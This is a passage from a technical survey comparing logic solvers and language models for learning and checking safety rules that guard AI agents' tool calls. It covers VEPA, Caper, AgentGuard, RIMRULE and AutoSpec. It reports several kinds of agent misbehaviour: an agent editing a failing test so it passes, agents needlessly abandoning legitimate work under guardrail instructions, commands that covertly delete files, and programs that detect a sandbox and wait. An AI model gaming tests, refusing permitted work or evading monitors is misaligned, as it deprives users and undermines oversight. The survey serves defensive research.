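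Random errors by the language model that reads the events affect learning much like wrong labels do, and penalties let ILP tolerate some of them. Errors can also be consistent. If the model treats every file in a folder called "legal" as confidential, both in the old traces and in new calls, ILP can learn a rule that works well with this mistake. But `confidential` in the rule then means "in the legal folder", which will mislead anyone who reads it. The rule may also stop working when the company replaces the model.

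### When the answer is "unknown"

Sometimes nobody knows whether the draft is confidential. ILP usually has no way to represent this, because it treats anything missing from the record as false. Cropper and Dumančić call this the closed-world assumption.

This is risky if the reader leaves out what it cannot determine. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a tool that extracts conditions such as `file_exists` from a coding agent's commands and checks them before the commands run. The tool omits any condition involving a name it cannot work out from the text, which is reasonable for its purpose of catching calls based on false assumptions. But in a guardrail that bans deletions, a command that deletes the file a variable refers to would produce no `deletes` fact, so the ban would not apply.

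A better approach is to use separate predicates for "confidential" and "known not to be confidential", and to give the guardrail a third response:

```
forbidden(A)   :- sends(A, D, R), outsider(R), confidential(D).
check_first(A) :- sends(A, D, R), outsider(R),
                  not confidential(D), not cleared(D).
```

The first rule forbids sending a confidential document to an outsider. The second holds the call if the recipient is an outsider and nobody has established whether the document is confidential. The guardrail can then try to find out with a read-only tool, as *PolicyGuide* recommends, and ask a person if that fails.

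Too many questions would bring back approval fatigue. If each of three facts is independently unknown 10% of the time, at least one is unknown in 27% of calls. The guardrail should therefore prompt for an unknown fact only when the answer could change the decision. The second rule partly does this, because it never holds a message to a colleague.

### Shells and code interpreters

The name of a tool like `delete_file` describes what it does, but a shell or a Python interpreter can do almost anything, and its single argument is a program. No checker can always determine from a program's text whether it will delete a file. If a program P deletes nothing, a new program that runs P and then deletes a file will delete the file only if P finishes. A perfect checker for deletions could therefore determine whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

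A predicate such as `deletes` is therefore an approximation for this kind of tool. A version that only looks for `rm` misses other ways of deleting, while a ban on anything the checker cannot rule out as a deletion will block many ordinary builds and tests.

Often the problem is simpler, because the call doesn't contain the program's text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for removing old build files and recompiling. What it removes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes only the `build` folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The two calls are identical, so no predicate based on the command's text can distinguish them.

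One solution is to replace the general tool with narrower ones. In tests on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, Tiffany and colleagues denied every agent a tool that runs arbitrary Python. Sapien also had to state which terminal commands a task could use, such as the text search `grep`. These restrictions make the predicates much more reliable, but they affected a handful of tasks that would otherwise have used Python for calculations. Somebody also has to write and maintain the narrower tools and choose the commands carefully, because the file-search command `find`, for example, can delete every file it finds.

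The other solution is to run the command in a sandbox and observe its effects. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, records what changes after each call because a safe and an unsafe call can look equally plausible. Wu and colleagues built an approval system, Caper, on the same idea. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to make. A language model compares this record with the user's request. Caper then either keeps the result or restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

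Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They gave the same approving model different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
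| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than observed effects, but only observed effects let the model recognise the safe twins. The added time and expense were small. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one, and on *SABER* the price of the model calls rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

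Caper leaves the decision to a language model, but its records could supply facts for ILP, such as `deletes(A, F)` for each file that disappeared. These would be far more accurate than facts guessed from the command's text. Deciding whether Dana wanted the file deleted would still take judgement.

A sandbox shows only what happened in one run. A program can behave differently on another day, or detect the sandbox and wait, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who try this. A sandbox also cannot take back an email or a payment. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that a language model operates, can undo changes to files but must isolate calls to outside services separately. Caper blocks network access during the trial run, so a command that needs a reply from an outside service may fail before it shows its full effects. For actions that involve outside services, a narrow tool whose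 arguments include the recipient and the file is a better source of facts.

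## Should a logic solver or a language model propose the rules?

Given facts about each labelled call, a solver such as Popper or ILASP can learn rules by searching those that its language bias permits. A language model can instead write a candidate rule directly, which another program can then test. Most recent work on agents uses the second approach, but nobody appears to have compared the two on the same agent actions. The closest comparison is the runway test in World2Rules, where the language model had less data than the solver and no checks.

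### Who proposes, who checks, who enforces

A developer also has to decide what checks a proposed rule and what enforces it. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write rules about using tools correctly, which the agent reads as advice. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives access rules from the user's request instead of learning them from examples. It does this before the agent calls any outside tool, so text planted in a web page cannot influence the rules. The user confirms the rules once, and a program applies them to every call.

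| Design | What proposes the rule | What checks it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper, by Cropper and Morel | a solver | Prolog, on every labelled example | a separate program, if the user adds one |
| AutoSpec | ILASP picks predicates and other code builds the edits | a replay of the labelled traces | AgentSpec, as the agent runs |
| ALBI, by Benterki and colleagues | a language model | Prolog, on every labelled example | a separate program, if the user adds one |
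| ILP-CoT, by Peng and colleagues | a language model gives the shape and an ILP system fills it in | the ILP system, on labelled pictures | nothing, since the rules classify pictures |
| *Reason Popper-ly* | Popper | Prolog, on every labelled example | a program that checks a model's reasoning steps |
| VEPA, by Nguyen and colleagues | a language model | a conflict checker and a count of past cases | a program, for events that a rule covers |
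| RIMRULE, by Gao and colleagues | a language model | new attempts at the failed tasks | nothing |
| *AgentGuard* | an automatic procedure that rewrites failures as rules | a list of criteria, such as support in a trace | nothing |
| ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues | software that reads the user's request | the user | a program, at every tool call |

The classifier that AutoSpec competed against has no row because it judges each trace directly and never writes a rule.

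### The case for the solver

A solver searches systematically. Popper, as Cropper and Morel describe it, stops only when it has found a rule set that fits every example or has no candidates left to test. Running out of candidates proves that no rule set within the language bias separates the allowed actions from the forbidden ones, so the developer should look for a wrong label, a missing predicate or a limit that is too tight. Twenty failed attempts by a language model don't prove this, because the next attempt might succeed. Benterki and colleagues acknowledge that ALBI gives up this guarantee. Popper also returns a shortest rule set, while a language model's answer may contain unnecessary conditions.

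The search is also the solver's weakness. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, the robot study with the towers, the researchers had Popper learn in stages because they expected a single search with broad background knowledge and a loose language bias to be difficult or impossible. ALBI's language models needed much less help. They received the predicates and each argument's direction, but none of the limits on variables, conditions and rules that Popper used on the same tasks.

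### The case for the language model

Nguyen and colleagues give the usual argument for a language model, which is that it can infer a general rule from specific violations. For example, if an agent wrongly sends confidential data to several outside recipients, the model can infer that such data should not leave the organisation.

This argument needs some care, because a solver can find the same rule if it has a predicate for outside recipients. The real difference appears when several rules fit equally well. Suppose a reviewer has labelled these calls:

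| Call | Confidential? | Outside recipient? | Sent by email? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, to a supplier | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
| e2, to a journalist | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |
| e3, a brochure to a customer | no | yes | yes | allowed |
| e4, a plan to a colleague | yes | no | no | allowed |

"Confidential and outside recipient" fits all four labels, and so does "confidential and sent by email". Both rules have three literals, so a solver that prefers short rules could return either. The email rule would let the agent send the plan to a journalist in a chat. A language model would probably choose the outside-recipient rule, because its training text contains many policies about outsiders and few that treat email as the danger.

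A language model that must keep to a fixed vocabulary cannot write the rule either if the vocabulary has no predicate for outside recipients. VEPA's language model has this restriction, but its vocabulary already includes the recipient's affiliation, so whoever designed the vocabulary had done part of the generalising.

In ALBI, a language model proposed better rules than a solver for Andersen's analysis, a standard method for working out what each pointer in a program may refer to. The task had no negative examples, so rules that were far too general also passed. Popper, the solver, returned rules that relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the four textbook rules on its first attempt, but it may have memorized them, which would not help with a company's private policy.

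On the same task, ALBI used GPT 5.4 Pro to simplify a correct rule, and the model produced a shorter one that passed every test but was wrong. A guardrail would be open to the same mistake if its log contained incidents but no allowed calls.

### How good are language models at inducing rules?

*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compared five language models with Popper on 105 small artificial datasets. The predicates had names like `p1` and `p2`, so the models could not guess a rule from the words. The datasets fell into seven classes by how their rules depended on one another. In the simplest class, each predicate leads to the next in a chain, while other classes have branches, alternative rules or recursion. The researchers corrupted the data at three levels by adding irrelevant facts and removing relevant ones. Each model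 had up to four attempts, and after each one Prolog reported which examples the model's rules got wrong.

The larger models had F1 scores within about 0.25 of Popper's on average. They had the most trouble with chains, where no model beat Popper at any noise level. This suggests they would probably struggle with rules that follow data through several steps, such as a secret that an agent copies, summarises and then sends. Noise also lowered F1 scores. On one class of branching rules, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.75 at the lowest noise level to 0.22 at the highest. Further attempts did not reliably help, and the researchers saw no significant gain after the third.

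Gandarela de Souza and colleagues deleted recursive rules from the models' answers before scoring them, which counted against the models because some classes contained recursion.

Newer models do much better on clean data. ALBI's three models solved every task, and so did Popper. The models were slower, averaging 334 to 1,632 seconds per task compared with 82 for Popper, although Popper needed almost 20 minutes on one hard task. Hiding the predicates' names could make the models' rules longer, and on one game Gemini's grew from eight literals to 18.

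These tasks had no wrong labels, so they don't show whether newer models still have GPT-4o's trouble with noise. They also come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. *SLR* (2025) can avoid the second problem because it generates new ILP tasks of chosen difficulty. It puts them into ordinary language and checks the answers in Prolog. Human accuracy is another useful standard, and in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some language models matched it when working out a logical rule from examples.

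### VEPA: a language model proposes and a program decides

Nguyen and colleagues built VEPA for a guardrail that has to keep changing while agents are at work. It processes events in batches, and each round has six steps:

1. A small language model reads each event and fills in a form with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Every entry must come from a fixed list. The model enters "unknown" if the trace does not contain the answer.
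2. The active rules allow or refuse the event, or abstain if none of them applies.
3. The system receives the correct labels for some of the events, normally half.
4. A larger language model sees the rules' mistakes along with cases that they got right. It proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. The system tries up to 30 patches per round.
5. A program rejects any patch that produces a malformed rule or a conflict, and returns the conflict to the model as an example to avoid.
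6. The program chooses among the remaining rule sets. A new rule still has no effect on events until enough past cases support it.

VEPA needs the conflict check because its rules can permit as well as forbid. Suppose one rule forbids any message that carries confidential data to an outsider, and another allows any message that the user has authorised. The checker can detect this conflict even if no message in the log matches both rules. Each condition restricts one field to certain values, so two rules can apply to the same event unless some field has no value that satisfies both. Here the rules restrict different fields, so one message could match both. Adding "and the user has not authorised it" to the first rule removes the overlap.

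VEPA scores each rule set that passes on repairing mistakes and on preserving correct decisions, each from 0 to 1, and picks the set whose lower score is highest. A set that scores 0.9 on repairs and 0.8 on preservation beats one with 0.7 and 0.95, even though it gets more previously correct decisions wrong. A company that cannot accept that trade-off would need a different way to choose.

### How much evidence does a rule need?

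VEPA treats the chance that a rule decides wrongly, q, as an unknown number. Before seeing any cases, it considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After s past cases that agree with the rule and c that contradict it, the plausibility of each value follows a Beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s).

The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%, meaning q is at least as likely to be below 5% as above it.

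With no contradictions, the probability that q exceeds 5% is 0.95^(s + 1). After 12 supporting cases this is 0.95¹³, or 51%, so the rule is not yet active. After 13 it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, and the rule becomes active. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

This is a lenient standard, since a rule that only just passes has almost a 50% chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that q is below 5%, VEPA would need 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the median so that the rules could grow quickly from few labels, and that a developer can make the test stricter.

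For rare disasters, however, even 13 cases may be too many, since a company should not have to lose 13 databases before a ban on deleting them takes effect. VEPA lets the developer set separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, and a person could also activate an important ban by hand.

### VEPA's results

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded traces from three benchmarks: ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. Together they contain 3,293 examples, split almost evenly between events to allow and events to refuse. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for refusals and permissions, so a guardrail cannot score well by refusing everything.

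By the last round, VEPA's F1 was 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best competitor. These scores include only the events that an active rule covered. Coverage rose over the rounds to about 80% on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench. A language model can judge the remaining events, but the formal guarantees do not apply to its decisions.

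The scores also cast doubt on the evidence test. Every active rule had an estimated error of 5% or less, but with labels this evenly balanced, an F1 of 0.76 to 0.81 means roughly a fifth to a quarter of the decisions were wrong. A likely reason is that VEPA counts past cases in a rule's favour even if they helped the language model write it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this makes the estimates optimistic, and suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule exists. Errors by the model that fills in the form may also contribute to the gap.

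When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, VEPA still reached 0.81. Two guardrails that keep their lessons as written notes for a language model reached 0.77 and 0.76. These are AGrail, which maintains a safety checklist, and LiSA, which stores written policies.

The researchers also tested VEPA with parts removed, using a mixture of the three benchmarks. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 when the system kept only its newest candidate instead of comparing several, and by 0.03 when every new rule became active at once. The version without the verifier put the model's patch straight into the rules, so it may also have lost the comparison between candidates. In that case, the conflict check alone accounts for less than the full 0.13.

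### Older rule learners come close

The baselines for VEPA included two conventional rule learners. RIPPER, from 1995, builds a set of if-then rules from a table of labelled examples. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as new examples arrive. Both took as input the forms that VEPA's small language model had filled in, with one yes-or-no column for each possible entry. The table gives the final F1 on the mixture of benchmarks by how many of the labels the systems received.

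| Labels revealed | Hoeffding tree | RIPPER | AGrail | LiSA | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

RIPPER did about as well as AGrail and LiSA, even though those two use a large language model to learn from mistakes. In another test, the researchers corrupted only the labels on attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83 and its best competitor scored 0.81. AGrail and LiSA both scored below 0.81, so the best competitor was probably one of the two conventional learners.

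VEPA's clearest advantage was keeping what it had learned. After the updates, it got 3.8% of previously correct cases wrong, compared with 6.6% for the Hoeffding tree, 8.5% for LiSA and 12.7% for RIPPER. RIPPER starts from scratch every round and has no mechanism for preserving earlier decisions.

The F1 comparison probably favors VEPA. The mixed-benchmark scores count only events that VEPA's active rules covered, and the 50% row matches those scores. VEPA could therefore abstain on events for which it had little evidence, while RIPPER had to classify every event VEPA selected. A fairer test would let RIPPER abstain too, or score all the systems on every event.

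Nguyen and colleagues cite ILP as earlier work on learning rules from noisy examples, but they did not test an ILP system. They argue that their task differs because the rules must change during use, the traces are in natural language, and each repair must preserve earlier decisions. None of these differences excludes ILP, because VEPA's parser handles the natural language before learning starts, and the method of Corapi and colleagues already searches for the smallest revision that keeps old cases correct. The full set of 3,293 examples is also well below the tens of thousands that FastLAS is meant to handle.

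Even so, this setting would barely have tested ILP's main strength, learning relational rules. Each VEPA event is a single row of fixed fields, and the rules cannot compare two events or relate one object to another. The paper lists temporal and relational rules as future work.

### Rules that nothing enforces

*AgentGuard* turns documented failures of coding agents into instructions for the agent. Of 642 failures, the researchers used 461, from 282 tasks, to produce the instructions, and kept 100 other tasks for testing. The process converted each of the 461 failures into a structured finding, then merged duplicate and overlapping findings to produce 15 instructions. The paper calls this process automatic but does not name the model or program that carries it out.

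Each instruction has five parts. In the paper's example, an agent that should fix a bug changes the failing test instead:

- When: the task asks for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- Do not: change the test so that it passes.
- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- Apply at: changes to the project and validation.

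The first three parts could be written as a logical rule with an exception. The fourth tells the agent what it can do instead, which a plain ban does not. Before acting, the agent loads the instructions for that kind of work. These instructions do not block actions or change the tools' permissions, so the agent can ignore them.

The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each test task, with and without the instructions. Every task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

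| Outcome | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned needlessly | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task completed correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The instructions clearly changed the agent's behaviour and added only about 2.5% to the cost of a run. But the agent still behaved abnormally in more than a quarter of the runs, and in 58 of 300 it needlessly dropped legitimate work. The fall in completed legitimate work was not statistically significant. Because every task had a planted problem, the test does not measure how often the agent would refuse ordinary work.

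The reviewers could see which runs had the instructions, which may have affected their judgements. The experiment also did not test general advice, such as a short warning to stay within the task, so it cannot separate the value of the learned rules from that of telling the agent to be careful.

### Letting a score do the pruning

RIMRULE also gives the agent advice, but its aim is correct use of tools and not safety. Gao and colleagues show a language model a failed attempt next to a correct one and have it write an if-then rule that would have prevented the mistake. They keep the rule only if the agent does better on the same task with it. A program then drops or generalises rules one at a time for as long as this reduces a total cost:

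cost = α × length of the rules − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)].

Here n is the number of failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the penalty for rule length. Like the scores in ILASP and MaxSynth, this score balances shorter rules against better results.

The second part of the formula gives the same score to rules that correct no failures as to rules that correct all of them. With 100 failures, the score is 50 if the rules correct 80, 67 if they correct 40, and 61 if they correct 30. Lower is better, so a rule set that corrects fewer than half of the failures can improve its score by correcting even fewer. Gao and colleagues reply that this does not happen in practice because the search starts from rules that already correct many failures. Counting the uncorrected failures, as MaxSynth counts errors, would avoid the problem.

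The pruning worked well in their tests, which used the small model Llama 3.2 on two benchmarks of tool use:

| Rules given to the agent | ToolHop, accuracy | BFCL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| All the proposed rules | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| Rules merged by a language model | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| Rules pruned by the score | 31.1% | 56.6% |

Filtering by score removed only five of 72 rules on ToolHop and 30 of 151 on BFCL. When a language model merged the rules instead, accuracy on BFCL was lower than with all the rules left in. This fits VEPA's result, where removing the deterministic checks did more damage than any other change. In both cases the language model was useful for suggesting rules, and a program was better at deciding which to keep.

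Gao and colleagues did not compare their method with symbolic rule learners, because they consider such learners too brittle for natural-language tasks. RIPPER's scores in the VEPA tests suggest otherwise, at least when a language model first turns the text into fixed fields and the only decision is to allow or refuse.

### Using both

A solver and a language model can also share the work of proposing rules, as in the system of Peng and colleagues. Another option for a guardrail is to have each propose a complete rule set from the same labels, then look for calls that one rule set allows and the other forbids. In the example of the four messages, the solver might return the email rule and the model the outsider rule. Only the outsider rule would forbid sending a confidential file to a journalist by chat. A reviewer can settle which rule is right by labeling that case, and the label stays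 in the log for every later round of learning.

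## Can people read, check and correct the rules?

A reviewer choosing between two rule sets has to know what each one would do. Supporters of ILP call its rules readable, which can refer to several abilities. A person understands a rule if they can predict its verdict on a new call. A program can check a rule set if it can prove something about every call the rules might apply to. An engineer can correct a rule if they can change it and predict which verdicts will change. In experiments, people did much better with short learned rules than with examples alone, although they still made many mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested whether people can repair a learned guardrail without causing new errors.

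### The general argument

*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) draws on existing research to compare ILP with deep learning on six properties relevant to safety. It qualifies almost every advantage it describes.

| Property | Advantage of ILP | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Stating requirements | Users can write them in logic and add them to the background knowledge | Human values are hard to write in logic, and learners that tolerate noise may violate requirements given only as examples |
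| Stability | Renaming a predicate or repeating an example does not change the result | Reversing one label can change it completely |
| Control over the search | Users limit the predicates, rule shapes and length | Very specific limits come close to writing the answer by hand |
| Verification | A program can often prove that the rules meet a requirement | The hardest cases may take too long |
| Editing | Engineers can add or remove single rules | The new set must remain consistent |
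| Transparency | People can inspect each predicate and rule | Invented predicates may be counter-intuitive, and complex programs are harder to follow |

Leech and colleagues conclude that ILP could have many of these properties in its "home domains", where the data are already symbolic, but they warn that systems combining ILP with neural networks tend to lose them. This warning applies to most guardrails for language-model agents, since a neural network often has to supply some of the facts.

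They also propose using ILP to build something much like a guardrail. People would supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP would turn them into rules, and people would check and edit the rules before another system used them. The proposal depends on people being able to supply the examples and to check and correct the rules.

### Do people understand learned rules?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie set a demanding standard for machine learning: a learner should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the data. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested ILP against this standard with 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog. The task came from an invented branch of chemistry and had the same structure as finding grandparents in a family tree.

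Of the 22 students who first tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on questions about the concept. After they saw the four rules that an ILP system had learned, their average rose to 5.24. The rules probably account for most of the gain, because another 21 students, who saw them without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33. Practice might explain some of it, since the same students took both tests.

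Even with the rules, the first group got a quarter of the answers wrong and the second almost two fifths. These were students trained in logic, reading a very short program. A reviewer who misjudged a guardrail's verdicts that often would miss many faults.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues had 78 students read programs that defined family relations. The programs were easier to understand when they used meaningful names, such as `father` and `mother`, instead of `q1` and `q2`. The students also had to name the relation each program defined. For the grandparent program, the 50 who answered correctly averaged 6.56 out of 7 on the other questions, while the 23 who answered incorrectly still averaged 5.04. A typical wrong answer was "grandfather". A reviewer could similarly predict most of a rule's verdicts while believing that it covers less than it does.

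Learned rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 who started with middling scores. During training, half of them saw the explanations and the other half saw only the correct moves.

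| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. After a standard correction for three comparisons, a result needs a p-value below about 0.017 to be statistically significant, and only the harm meets that threshold. A student sample showed no clear effect, but the analysis included only nine students. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also showed no consistent effect, possibly because many of the adults already played well.

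Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". An explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. They measure the first limit by the number of possible programs with n rules. With m rule shapes, p predicates and at most j conditions per rule, this number is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

The island game had four shapes, two predicates and at most two conditions per rule, which gives 32ⁿ possible programs with n rules. The researchers estimated from the players' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle about two rules, or 1,024 possible programs, and the students about four, or roughly a million. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules, or 34 billion possible programs.

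These limits may be too strict for someone reviewing a guardrail. The players had to remember the strategy and apply it themselves, whereas a reviewer can keep the rules on screen and take notes. But the experiment shows that people can do worse with a correct explanation than with no explanation.

Translating the rules into fluent English may not help people understand them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain programs that ILP had learned for finding faults in electrical circuits. They also tested the method on programs from earlier studies, for the island game and a sorting algorithm. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, scored the new explanations of these programs above those studies' handwritten templates. In a trial with people, however, the explanations of the circuit programs gave no advantage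 over learning without explanations. Short explanations by experts did help participants who had started with higher scores. The authors call these results exploratory, but a developer should not take a language model's rating as evidence that people understand a rule.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were likely to misinterpret very clear explanations, even when everything in them was true. It recommends testing what people wrongly infer as well as what they understand correctly.

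### What ten practitioners thought of AutoSpec

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the explanations of a language-model classifier. All ten had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. They looked at two coding scenarios and two robot scenarios, each with the trace, its correct label and both explanations, and then gave ratings from 1 to 5.

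| Question | AutoSpec | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to understand the decision? | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy would it be to change the method to improve it? | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| How far would you trust it in production? | 4.80 | 2.77 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In 120 comparisons, the practitioners rated AutoSpec higher 101 times and the two equally the other 19 times. The gap was largest for ease of change. The practitioners suggested precise edits to the rules but doubted that a new instruction to the classifier would have only the intended effect.

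The study shows a strong preference, but it did not test understanding. Participants already knew the correct label, so they did not have to predict a verdict or notice a wrong one. The paper also does not report that anyone ran the suggested edits to see whether they worked. The 120 comparisons came from only ten people. With 40 ratings per question, a mean of 4.97 implies 39 fives and one four. Ratings this close to the maximum cannot distinguish a fairly clear rule from a very clear one.

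The comparison also leaves out handwritten rules. Ma and colleagues argue that these are AutoSpec's starting point and have the same symbolic form, so they are not a competing way of learning from feedback. That is a fair reason to include the classifier, but the ratings then mostly reflect the difference between rules and a classifier's explanations. Readers cannot tell from the ratings whether the exceptions and rules that AutoSpec adds make an expert's original rules harder to follow.

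Explanations can also influence people's actions. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* (Göbel, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) studied Dare2Del, an assistant that suggests files to delete, using rules that people write or that it learns from their feedback. In three experiments with 61, 33 and 73 participants, explanations made people more willing to accept its suggestions, but people also needed to be able to verify the suggestions to trust the system. Greater acceptance is useful only when a suggestion is right, and a persuasive explanation could lead someone to delete the wrong file.

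A better test of a guardrail would give participants rules with a known fault, with some getting learned rules and others handwritten ones. Participants would predict the verdicts on unlabelled calls and repair the rules. The researchers would then run the repaired rules on further calls.

### Two checks that a program can make

A program can find some faults that a careful reader would miss. The network rules from AutoSpec's running example are short enough to show how:

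```
forbidden(E) :- net_call(E), not is_pkg_mgr(E).
forbidden(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E).
```

The first rule forbids network calls except by package managers, which install and publish software. The second forbids any call that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer. A reader might conclude that package managers are free to use the network.

People can first check whether the rules block something the agent has to do. Suppose its task is to publish a package on a public website. The package manager must read a password or token and contact the site, so all four predicates hold. The exception in the first rule applies, but the second rule has no exception and blocks the call.

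Four yes-or-no predicates have 16 possible combinations, and these two rules forbid seven of them. A program can check all 16 for one that meets a task's requirements without breaking a rule. Publishing requires both `rd_cred` and `ext_host`, which the rules forbid together, so the agent cannot do that task. Installing a public package does not require credentials, so the program finds an allowed combination.

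The second check looks for opposite verdicts on the same call. AutoSpec's rules only forbid, so they cannot contradict one another. Suppose a developer adds a permission for package-manager calls that the user has requested:

```
permitted(E) :- is_pkg_mgr(E), requested(E).
```

The program compares this permission with each ban. It cannot conflict with the first ban, because one requires `is_pkg_mgr` to be true and the other requires it to be false. It can conflict with the second, because all four of their conditions can hold at once. As an example, the program reports a requested package-manager call that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer. VEPA makes a similar check before it accepts a change to its rules.

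The background knowledge should exclude impossible combinations of predicates, or the program will report conflicts that cannot happen. AutoSpec's largest vocabulary has 24 predicates, which give about 17 million combinations, and a computer can still list them all. For larger vocabularies, a solver can search for a combination that causes a conflict without listing every one.

Leech and colleagues describe a more general method: add the opposite of a requirement to the rules and check for a contradiction. Suppose the requirement is that no call may both read credentials and contact an outside computer. Its opposite is that some call e does both and is not forbidden. The second ban entails that e is forbidden, which is a contradiction, so the rules meet the requirement for every possible call. Leech and colleagues give this method for Datalog rules. Rules that contain `not` need a solver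 that supports it, such as an answer set programming solver.

### Changing a rule and foreseeing the effect

To let the agent publish its package, the developer might add an exception to the second ban:

```
forbidden(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E), not requested(E).
```

The agent can now publish, and the conflict is gone. But a program that compares the old and new bans will find three combinations that have changed from forbidden to allowed. One of them, with no package manager and no detected network call, covers the credential-stealing script that the second ban is meant to block. If the user asks the agent to run that script, the new exception allows the theft.

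A narrower exception applies only to package managers:

```
forbidden(E) :- rd_cred(E), ext_host(E), not wanted_pkg(E).
wanted_pkg(E) :- is_pkg_mgr(E), requested(E).
```

This version changes two combinations, both involving a package manager. It could still allow a malicious package to steal credentials during an installation the user requested. The developer might accept that risk or add a predicate that distinguishes publishing from installing. A program can list every combination a change affects, but a person has to decide whether to let the agent make those calls.

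Testing both edits on old traces might not have revealed the difference, because the two versions would score the same if no trace contained a requested script that stole credentials. Comparing the rules directly also covers combinations that have never occurred.

The next round of learning may also undo an edit if the old rule still fits the labels better. The developer can prevent this by adding a labelled example for each edit or by locking the rule so that the learner can't revise it. Correcting a rule by changing labels is less predictable than editing it directly, because reversing a single label can produce a completely different rule set.

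### What a readable name can hide

None of these checks test the predicates themselves. AutoSpec's robot experiment, for example, uses a predicate called `near_danger_zone`, which Ma and colleagues describe as checking whether the robot is approaching a hazard such as a stove, a knife or a fire. A reader can't tell from the name how close counts as near, whether a cold stove counts as a hazard, or how the underlying function locates the knife.

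Suppose one version of the function defines "near" as within half a metre and another as within two metres. A rule that forbids the robot to carry liquid near a danger zone would look the same with either version. With the first, the robot might spill water on a hot stove from a metre away. With the second, it might be unable to carry a glass of water across a small kitchen. Meaningful names helped the students who read about family relations because `father` meant father, but a familiar name can mislead readers when the code does something different.

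The uncertainty is greater when the robot relies on a neural network to recognise the knife in a camera image. A solver can prove that the robot never carries liquid when `near_danger_zone` is true, but the proof does not cover a knife that the network fails to recognise. Proving how the network will behave is much harder. Leech and colleagues reported in 2020 that methods guaranteed to reach an answer could handle networks with thousands of nodes, far fewer than most image models have.

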